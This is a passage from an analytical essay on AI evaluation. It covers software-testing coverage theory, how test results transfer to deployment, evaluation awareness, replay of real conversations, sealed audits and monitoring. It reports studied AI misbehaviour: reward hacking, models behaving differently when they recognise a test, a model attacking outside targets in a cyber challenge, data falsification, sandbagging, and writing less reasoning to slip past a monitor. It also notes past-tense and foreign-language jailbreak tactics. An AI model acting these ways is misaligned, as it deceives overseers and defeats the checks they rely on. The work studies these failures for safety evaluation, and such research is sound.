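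Angell and colleagues then tested whether extreme value methods could predict the worst risk on unseen queries. They generated 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, made forecasts from 30% of the paraphrases and checked them against the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easier than it sounds. They split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, and the group they predicted was little more than twice the size of the group they forecast from.

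*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for rare behaviours in stages. The program generates prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, and varies them to find even more extreme answers. If each stage keeps the top tenth, the prompts that remain after three stages represent about 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution. The program could find extremely long answers and estimate their probability with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the results don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

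In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave with real users. They took conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003% of traffic, roughly the bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. Their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But they predicted "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training reward, in only 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and later found it in 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

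## Coverage and the choice of test cases

A tester can try only a tiny share of the inputs most systems might receive, so someone has to choose which ones. In the 1970s, computer scientists hoped to find rules for choosing test cases that would guarantee that any program that passed was correct. This turned out to be impossible for programs in general. Testers now mostly rely on coverage, which measures how much their test cases exercise. Coverage is good at exposing gaps in a test but is a much weaker guide to how likely the test was to find a fault.

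### Goodenough and Gerhart's ideal test

Goodenough and Gerhart set out the hope in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They studied selection criteria, which are rules for what counts as a thorough set of test cases. "Run every line of the program at least once" is one such rule, and many different test sets satisfy it. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, puts their two main definitions into logical notation. In words, they are:

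- A criterion is "reliable" if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that the program either passes all of them or fails all of them.
- A criterion is "valid" if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion makes the program fail.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing a single test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. A faulty program would fail at least one such test set because the criterion is valid, and would then fail all of them because the criterion is reliable.

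For example, a museum's ticket program is supposed to charge visitors under 12 half price, but the programmer wrote "12 or under", so the program undercharges 12-year-olds and charges everyone else correctly.

| Rule for choosing tests | Result | "Reliable" | "Valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One age from 20 to 60 | Always passes | Yes | No |
| One age from 0 to 20 | Fails only if the tester picks 12 | No | Yes |
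| Ages 11, 12 and 13 | Always fails | Yes | Yes |

Goodenough and Gerhart call a rule for choosing tests "reliable" if the tests it allows give consistent results. Testing one age from 20 to 60 is reliable in this sense, although it can't find the fault at age 12. If reliability means the probability of finding the fault, that rule scores 0%, testing a random age from 0 to 20 scores about 5% (1 in 21), and testing 11, 12 and 13 scores 100%. Their "valid" is also weaker than it sounds. Testing one age from 0 to 20 is valid only because a tester might pick 12, and a pass under that rule is poor evidence that the program is correct.

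### Two results that ended the hope

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no computable strategy can produce reliable test data for every program. In yet another sense of the word, Howden calls test data reliable if they reveal an error whenever the program has one, a detection rate of 100%. Such a test set always exists, since one input that exposes the fault is enough, but no algorithm can find one for every program. If an algorithm could, running the tests it generated would show whether any given program was correct, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

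The other result, from Weyuker and Ostrand's *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980), is that for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a fault but passes every test set that satisfies the criterion. Those test sets all give the same result, so the criterion is reliable. This is why no row of the museum table could contain two noes, and why having only one of the properties doesn't distinguish a good criterion from a bad one.

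Staats (2011), in *The Influence of Multiple Artifacts on the Effectiveness of Software Testing*, describes two further objections by Weyuker and Ostrand. The first is that whether a criterion has these properties depends on the program. If the museum's programmer fixes the mistake at 12 but makes a similar one at 65, where a pensioners' discount starts, testing ages 11, 12 and 13 is no longer valid. The second objection has the same structure as the extrapolator's circle: to know that a criterion has both properties, a tester would need to know what the faults are, and would then have little reason to test.

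The either-or result, Staats notes, assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, but chatbots often don't. If a chatbot gives a bad answer to a prompt 1% of the time, it can pass a test set today and fail the same one tomorrow, so the criterion isn't reliable. It also isn't valid if validity requires a test set that is sure to expose the fault.

Testing can still prove that programs in some narrower classes are correct. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* considers only control structures that move between a fixed number of states. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests can show that a program matches a correct one if both belong to a known finite class. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the class, so squaring the size only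 doubles the bound.

In principle, this even applies to a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each is one of about 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion possible models, so the bound is around a trillion tests. But the testers would also need a correct model to compare it with.

### Structural coverage

Zhu, Hall and May write in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that researchers responded to these results by looking for practical approximations. The best known is structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests exercise. For example, the condition "if the visitor is 12 or under" has two outcomes, true and false. Path coverage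 is the share of complete routes through the program, from start to finish, that the tests follow.

Testing the museum's program on a 5-year-old and a 40-year-old gives 100% coverage by all three measures but misses the fault, which affects only one of the 13 ages that take the half-price route. One test per route would be enough if every route were what Weyuker and Ostrand call a revealing subdomain, a group of inputs that the program gets either all right or all wrong.

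In real programs, a passing test often doesn't show that other inputs following the same path will work. Rapps and Weyuker (1985), in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, use a small program that raises x to the power y and adds 1. With x = 2 and y = −1, it correctly returns 1.5. With x = 0 and y = −1, it follows the same path but divides by zero. The program also repeats a step once for each unit of y, so its number of paths is unlimited and no finite set of tests can cover them all. Rapps and Weyuker propose checking instead that the tests follow values from where the program sets them to where it uses them.

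Structural coverage also cannot reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, or return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version leaves out that check. A test with n = 1 and m = 5 runs every line of the faulty version and passes, so a second test with n = 7 and m = 5 adds nothing to the coverage score, even though it exposes the fault.

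### Partitions, random tests and patterns of use

Most coverage criteria are forms of partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tests at least one from each. The alternative is to choose inputs at random. Which method is better depends on how well the groups match the faults. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs and fails on 10 of them, and the tester can run only ten tests.

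| How the tester chooses ten inputs | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000, allowing repeats | 9.6% |
| One from each of ten equal groups, each with one failing input | 9.6% |
| One from each of ten equal groups, with all the failing inputs in one group | 10% |
| One from each of ten groups, one of which consists of the ten failing inputs | 100% |
| One from each of nine groups that contain a single correct input, and one from the other 991 inputs | 1.0% |

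Testing equal groups never does worse than random choice, but the gain here is slight. A large gain requires a group in which failures are concentrated, and a bad partition wastes most of the tests. Staats reports that Hamlet and Taylor and several later authors reached a similar conclusion in theoretical work, though Gutjahr later made a stronger case for partitions.

In random testing, testers must also decide how likely each input should be. They can follow the operational profile, which describes how often users give the system each kind of input. Suppose one fault affects 1 use in 100 and another affects 1 in 100,000. If testers sample 300 uses from the operational profile, they have a 95% chance of seeing the common fault and a 0.3% chance of seeing the rare one. Finding the common fault first is usually the right priority, because fixing it removes 99.9% of the failures. A tester who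 looks for strange inputs might find the rare fault first, and fixing that one would barely improve the program.

The priority changes if the rare fault is much more harmful, for example if it gives a patient a lethal dose. Testers then have to search for it deliberately, but the results of that search don't show how often the program fails in use.

Some faults appear only under certain combinations of settings. Ten settings with two options each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen runs are enough to include every combination of options for any two of the settings. With three settings, four runs are enough:

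| Run | Language | Web search | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Off | Off |
| 2 | English | On | On |
| 3 | French | Off | On |
| 4 | French | On | Off |

These runs would reveal a chatbot failure that always occurs in French with web search on, but not one that occurs only when extended reasoning is also on.

### Whether high coverage predicts finding faults

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 test suites by choosing random subsets of the developers' tests. A tool planted small faults in the programs, such as a reversed condition, and they counted how many each suite detected. They measured the relationship between coverage and the number of faults found with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank the suites in the same order and about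 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of all sizes, the correlation (τ) between coverage and fault detection was between 0.79 and 0.95. Because larger suites both run more code and find more faults, they also compared only suites with the same number of tests, and the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites and the type of coverage. Stricter types of coverage were hardly better predictors than statement coverage.

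Tests can run a line of code without checking its result, and for one database program, suites with higher coverage tended to find a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran (τ = −0.35).

The study has some weaknesses. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that a planted change was harmless if the developers' full test suite missed it, so they excluded up to 35% of the planted changes in a program. Few of their suites had very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage starts to matter only at high levels.

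Gopinath and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion the same year in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared many open-source projects instead of many suites for one project, and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many planted faults a suite would detect. The two results are compatible. If a developer knows only that one project has 20% coverage and another has 90%, they should expect the second to have better tests, partly because it probably has more of them. But rewriting 100 tests to raise their coverage won't necessarily make them find more faults.

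Gopinath and Holmes later worked on the question together. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to estimate the probability that a test set meeting a given coverage goal will detect a particular fault. This estimate is more useful than the coverage percentage because it is a measure of the test's reliability.

### What coverage can mean for a language model

Structural coverage is almost useless for a language model, because a single prompt typically runs nearly all of its code. The model's learning is stored in its weights, so some researchers have tried measuring how many of its artificial neurons the tests activate instead. In the simplest version, a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

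Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such measures on five language models. The measures tracked the diversity of the test inputs fairly well, rising as expected in 26 of 33 set-ups for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise added. Most of the increase therefore came from the inputs being new, whether or not they exposed an error. Using neuron coverage to guide the search for inputs that fool the model helped by only 3% to 5%. The models came from older families such as BERT and GPT-2, and these measures would take more computation on much larger models.

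Tambon and colleagues test code that a language model has written from a prompt, and measure the share of the prompt's requirements that the tests cover. To decide whether a test covers a requirement, they steer a language model's attention towards that requirement and check whether this raises the probability that the model gives to the test following from the prompt. Tests generated to raise this share found 49% of the faults on one benchmark and 57% on another, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to raise code coverage.

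An evaluator could treat a chatbot's written rules as a list of requirements in the same way. This would help find rules that nobody has tested, but it can't reveal a rule the developer should have written but didn't.

AI agents take actions as well as answering, so evaluators have more to cover. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five coverage measures for agents: the tools the agent uses, the decision paths it takes, the states it reaches, the boundary cases it meets and the underlying models it runs on. The same test can score very differently on these measures. A run of five tool calls can use all four of an agent's tools, which gives 100% tool coverage, but it covers only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of five calls (4⁵). Even running a path once may not be enough, since an agent that fails on it one time in 20 will usually pass.

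For a bank's AI assistant, four kinds of coverage would compare as follows.

| What the evaluator counts | Example of an item | What 100% coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Mortgages | A fault that depends on how the customer words the question |
| Behaviours | Revealing another customer's balance | A harmful behaviour that nobody listed |
| Conditions | A long conversation in French | A fault that needs several conditions at once |
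| Paths | Looking up an account, then sending an email | A failure that occurs only occasionally on that path |

Safety benchmarks often cover many topics but few conditions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorted 40 benchmarks by ten categories of risk. At least three benchmarks focused on each category except robustness, which had none. But 34 of the 40 ran the agents in sandboxes, and only 5 used more realistic containerised or live environments. All nine benchmarks on risks from interacting agents used sandboxes and restricted the agents' tools. Seven benchmarks covered memory, but none tested whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which has happened in real incidents.

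Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks covered three different risks. Still, a good result on one benchmark is little reason to expect a good result on the others.

### When the list is incomplete

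A coverage percentage is calculated from a list of everything the test could cover, and the evaluator usually writes that list. If a test covers 20 of 25 categories, its coverage is 80%. Deleting the five untested categories, or merging them with tested ones, raises the figure to 100% without adding any tests.

Measured coverage also depends on how threats are weighted. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found that three benchmarks covered at most 25% of the cells in a matrix of threats, but about 80% when each cell was weighted by the number of techniques listed in it. The higher figure mostly reflects where researchers have already looked. Neither figure accounts for how often the threats occur or how much harm they do.

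Deriving the categories from observed failures makes the list less arbitrary, but it ties the list to the systems that produced those failures. *FailureScope* (2026) groups the failures of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights into 25 categories, and does not claim that the list would apply to systems as capable as GPT-5 without being rebuilt. A more capable model may fail in ways that weaker ones couldn't, and a test that fully covers the old list would have no cases for those failures.

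Evaluators can sometimes estimate how much a list of failure categories leaves out. Suppose they sort 200 failures from real use into categories, and ten categories contain just one failure each. The Good–Turing estimate divides those ten failures by the total of 200, which suggests that about 5% of future failures will belong to categories not yet on the list. The method requires a random sample of failures, which a red team's findings are not, and assumes that use stays the same. It also can't account for failures that nobody recognises, or measure how harmful the missing 5% will be.

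## From test conditions to deployment

If a model fails on none of 1,000 test prompts, its failure rate on prompts like those is probably below 0.3%. But its users will send other prompts, and without a further assumption, a test with no failures, however large, puts no limit on how often the model will fail on those. Kaur proves this in a few lines. Let Q be the distribution the test prompts were drawn from, and P the distribution of prompts in use.

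1. Take a group of prompts, A, that is very rare under Q and very common under P.
2. Suppose the model fails on every prompt in A and on no others.
3. Its failure rate is then Q(A) in the test and P(A) in use.
4. The chance of a clean result on n test prompts is (1 − Q(A))ⁿ, which is close to 1 if Q(A) is small enough.
5. P(A) can be as close to 100% as anyone likes, so a clean result is compatible with almost any failure rate in use.

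Suppose a bank draws test prompts for its assistant from a source in which one prompt in a million is in Portuguese. It then releases the assistant in Brazil, where 99% of its customers write in Portuguese. If the assistant gets every Portuguese prompt wrong, it still has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 1,000 prompts, and a 90% chance of passing one of 100,000.

No real bank would make this mistake, because everyone knows that language matters to a chatbot. But that knowledge doesn't come from the test. It is an example of what a linking assumption has to supply: a premise that connects results under test conditions to behaviour under deployment conditions. Three such assumptions are together enough to carry a failure rate from the test to real use:

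- Overlap: every condition that occurs in use also occurs in the test.
- Stability: within each condition, the system fails as often in use as it did in the test.
- Non-reaction: the system doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it.

Non-reaction could count as part of overlap, since in ordinary use nobody is testing the system, and no ordinary test includes that condition. It is worth naming separately because evaluators can't ensure it by adding more kinds of prompt.

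### Correcting for a different mix

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones, and long conversations make up a much smaller share of the test than of real use.

| | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 0.1% | 95% | 60% |
| Long conversations | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.35% | 2.1% |

The evaluator measures 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%. Users will experience 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% ≈ 2.1%, six times as much. If the three assumptions hold and the evaluator knows the mix in use, the correction is simple. Writing z for a condition and P*(z) for its share of real use,

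failure rate in use = Σ P(failure | z) × P*(z)

This is reweighting, the same calculation a family doctor used to work out a test's detection rate for a new mix of severe and mild cases. It can make the estimate much less precise. In a test of 2,000 conversations, only 100 would be long. Five failures in those 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of 1.6% to 11.3% in long conversations, so the overall rate in use could be from about 0.7% to 4.6%.

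Results with no failures are weaker evidence about deployment in the same way. If all 2,000 conversations had succeeded, the failure rate on the test's mix would be below 0.15% with 95% confidence. For the mix in deployment, the bound would be about 1.2%, because every failure might occur in long conversations and the test included only 100 of them. An evaluator who knows this beforehand should test more long conversations.

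Evaluators often know the mix of conditions in deployment only roughly, but they can still limit how far a change in the mix could move the overall failure rate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proves that the rate can move by at most the share of use that changes condition, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. Here 35% of use moves from short to long and the gap is 4.9 percentage points, so the overall rate can move by at most 1.7 points, which equals the actual change.

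A condition can also be in the test but too rare to affect the result. deVadoss considers a system that fails on 15% of tasks for one user in 100 and on 2% for everyone else. An auditor will approve it only if a test on 400 randomly chosen tasks shows that its overall failure rate is below 5%. deVadoss calculates that the system passes 85% of the time. Passing it is correct if the claim is about the average user, but the result is no evidence about the small group, which contributes about four of the 400 tasks. Judging that group reliably would take about 312 of its own tasks, or 31,200 tasks chosen at random.

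If a condition is missing from the test, reweighting the results can't make up for it. Suppose real use is 55% short typed conversations, 35% long typed ones and 10% spoken ones, and nobody tested speech. The typed conversations contribute 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate. The spoken ones could contribute anything from 0 to 10, so the overall rate is somewhere between 1.8% and 11.8%. Testing a million more typed conversations would barely narrow that range. Narrowing it substantially would require data on spoken conversations, or a good reason to think that they go much like typed ones.

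### Reasons for expecting a result to transfer

Whether a test result will hold in deployment is a problem of external validity. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study a version they call transportability, in which researchers have measured a treatment's effect in an experiment on one population and want to know its effect in another population that they can only observe.

Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the answer is to reweight by age, using the formula above. Now suppose the researchers recorded people's language skills instead of their age, and these also differ between the cities. Skill has no influence on the treatment's effect, but it goes along with age, which does. There are two possibilities:

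- The cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire the skills younger. The Los Angeles result then applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would spoil it.
- Skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, and New Yorkers are older. The result then needs correcting.

If nobody recorded age, the data can look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion and not a statistical one, because choosing the right formula requires knowing why the populations differ.

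Conversation length could be a similar stand-in. Suppose the chatbot fails on 10% of conversations that contain contradictory instructions and on no others. Half of the long test conversations contained such instructions, which produced the 5% failure rate. If only a tenth of users' long conversations contain them, the failure rate for long conversations in use is 1%, and the overall rate is about 0.5%. The rate for long conversations was not stable between test and use because the failures depended on contradictory instructions, not length. The evaluator who reweighted by length therefore announced 2.1%, more than four times the actual overall rate.

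Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to record assumptions about how two populations differ. The researcher draws arrows from causes to effects and marks each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. The researcher assumes that every unmarked variable has the same mechanism in both. If every variable is marked, the populations might have nothing in common, and no result transfers.

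They also observe that researchers would rather list "threats" to validity than state the assumptions that would justify a conclusion. Mentioning a threat sounds prudent and avoids the criticism that a stated assumption invites. AI evaluation reports follow the same pattern. A warning that models may act differently outside a simulation is hard to dispute but of no use to the reader. An assumption that failure rates in simulated coding tasks are within a factor of three of the real ones is useful because it could turn out to be false.

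### Attack benchmarks and ordinary users

Kaur measured how closely two popular benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored the similarity of prompts both by the words they share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning.

| | Shared words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
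| Benchmark prompts compared with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts compared with user prompts | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts resemble one another more than three times as much as they resemble users' prompts. Kaur adds that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant range of requests. The evidence for redundancy is mixed, because the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user prompts when Kaur measured the distance between whole sets of prompts.

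The comparison is good evidence that these benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers meant them to imitate attackers. A benchmark that differs greatly from ordinary requests could still closely resemble real attacks, and Kaur makes no claim about how closely these do. Checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur doesn't know of one and considers creating it a higher priority than building bigger benchmarks.

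Similar wording is also only a rough guide to similar failure rates. A small rewording can turn a refusal into an answer, and two prompts with no words in common can both be refused. Kaur notes that attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense or in another language. A model that has learned to refuse particular wordings will do well on a benchmark built from them, but it will refuse less reliably when the same requests are worded differently.

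### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines non-reaction only if it changes how the model behaves. Researchers know much more about whether models recognise tests than about how this recognition affects their behaviour.

One way to measure whether models recognize tests is to show them a transcript and ask whether it came from one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

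Li and colleagues treat such figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The models also tended to mistake real use for testing, and in one experiment they labelled real coding sessions as tests about half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 distinguished tests from real use more sharply on other material. Williams and colleagues found that it classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

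Models mention tests less often when nobody asks about them. The figures below come from Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Material | Sign of awareness | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Real ChatGPT conversations | Written reasoning | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tests for scheming | Written reasoning | 26.8% |
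| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, same reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's behavioural tests | Internal activations | About 29% of transcripts |

Much of a model's awareness of being tested does not appear in its written reasoning. In the Mythos Preview tests, 7.6% of turns showed clear signs of this awareness, and in about six out of seven of those turns the signs were only in the model's internal activations. Anthropic describes the awareness of its later Mythos 5 model as significant and not always verbalized. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 states its awareness significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple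 statistical probe of the activations could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it covered.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Studies conflict on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. The paper also cites a 2026 study which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Li and colleagues, however, cite several experiments, including Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.7, in which safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the activations linked to this awareness.

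These findings are compatible. If models that notice a test usually don't mention it, then many of the runs with no mention of a test are ones in which the model noticed it. Comparing runs with and without a mention will therefore understate the effect of awareness. Altering the model's activations avoids this problem, but it requires access to the model's internals and might change something besides awareness.

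Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside the challenge, for instance by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are simulated, the test overstates the danger. The institute was still investigating this, and noted that other models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated during real security incidents.

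Apollo Research drew a stricter conclusion from its tests of Astra. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days. This seems right for a claim about real use, though the difference between the two models in the test still needs an explanation.

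### How often a model that recognises an audit is wrongly approved

deVadoss calculates how much damage recognition could do. An auditor gives a system 400 tasks and approves it if it fails on 11 or fewer, which would be strong evidence that its failure rate is below 5%. The system recognises each task as part of the audit with probability d. When it does, it fails 60% less often. If its failure rate in real use is p, its failure rate in the audit is

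p × (1 − 0.6d)

All the systems in the table fail more than 5% of the time in use, so the auditor ought to reject every one.

| Failure rate in use | Wrongly approved if it recognises no tasks | If it recognises half | If it recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 12.2% |

A system that fails on 6% of real tasks but recognises every audit task fails on only 2.4% of the audit tasks, or about 10 in 400. A larger audit would make the problem worse, because with 4,000 tasks the auditor would measure the 2.4% more precisely and approve the system almost every time.

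The figures come from arithmetic, and deVadoss tested no real model. GPT-5.2's near-perfect recognition of traditional tests suggests that d can be close to 1. The 60% is the least certain input, because nobody has a general estimate of how much recognition lowers a model's failure rate. If recognition lowered the rate by only 10%, the system that fails on 6% of tasks would still fail on 5.4% of the audit, and the auditor would almost always reject it.

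### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to remove the cues. This is hardest for AI agents, because a test has to imitate the files they read, the programs they run and the services they contact. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the responses of an agent's tools, then asked GPT-5.4 to identify the real session in pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, GPT-5.4 chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

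That is a strong result, but it concerns only one judge, and a more capable model may notice things that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI repeated the comparison for Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the simulated session won 42.6% of the time. Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Evaluators can remove only the cues they know about, so they need to measure recognition again for each new model.

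Another approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. The researchers knew what to look for because they had created the reaction themselves, but evaluators of an ordinary model don't have that knowledge.

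### Replaying real conversations

Instead of writing test prompts, evaluators can have a new model continue real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did for their forecasts at OpenAI. Because the prompts come from actual users, their mix largely matches that in deployment. The replayed conversations also show few signs of being tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

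When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only the categories where Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods. Replay did less well against the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. It was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, mostly because many rates had hardly changed.

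Williams and colleagues also worked out which assumption had failed when a forecast was wrong. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to isolate the effect of the simulated surroundings, since any difference from its real record had to come from the replay. They then compared this with a replay of the older model's conversations to isolate the effect of the mix. The largest errors came mainly from the surroundings. With perfect surroundings, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. Stability was therefore a bigger problem than the mix. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation.

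Overlap between the test data and deployment is harder to achieve. The ChatGPT data left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, and every conversation with an attached file. A new model may also attract uses that the old one couldn't handle, and records of past conversations won't contain those. Outsiders have to rely on public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used it, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to be useful.

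Non-reaction is also in some doubt. The reassuring 5.1% comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue its predecessor's. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation looks depends on which model wrote it, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. When OpenAI used Astra to replay employees' coding sessions, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI considers the last comparison weak because several models produced the original sessions. It also found that Astra's advantage over Sol in serious misbehaviour changed little, from 53% to 57%, when it excluded sessions in which either model had mentioned a test. However, this check can't exclude sessions in which a model noticed the test but didn't mention it.

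### Auditing and monitoring after release

An evaluator who samples real use directly needs none of the three assumptions for the period sampled. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit. Before the period starts, the auditor randomly picks which upcoming tasks to examine and publishes an encrypted record of the choice so that nobody can alter it later. The system handles all its tasks as usual, and the auditor judges the chosen ones afterwards. The system has no information about which tasks were chosen, so it can't behave better on them. In the example above, the chance of wrongly approving the system that fails on 6% of tasks stays at 0.2%, however well it recognises ordinary audits.

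The method works only if an independent checker can tell afterwards whether a task went wrong, and if the system can't detect the checking while it works. deVadoss has not yet tried it on a real system. Like a limited release, the method can't prevent the failures it counts, so it is unsuitable for failures that would be disastrous.

Continuous monitoring can stop some failures in progress. With Astra's release, OpenAI began using a monitor that reads the model's actions and written reasoning in all outside use where the model operates tools. One reason to keep such checks running is that a rate of misbehaviour measured in the first month of deployment may not hold in the sixth. Williams and colleagues found that these rates typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of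 this.

Monitoring can also change a model's behaviour. OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor that reads its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. When testers instructed it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It can also do far more than earlier models without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI observed most of this while pushing the model to evade its monitors, and found that Astra respected restrictions more overall than its predecessor did. But OpenAI's monitor has never correctly flagged the most severe category of misbehaviour outside artificial tests. Either that behaviour hasn't occurred or the monitor has missed it, and OpenAI can't determine which through more monitoring of the same kind.

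## Measuring a method's success on systems with planted faults

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a fault that was there. The most direct way to check this is to plant faults, so that the tester knows the right answer, and count how many the method finds. But this measures the detection rate for planted faults, and people who rely on an audit want to know the rate for natural ones.

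### Known positives in laboratories, software and aircraft

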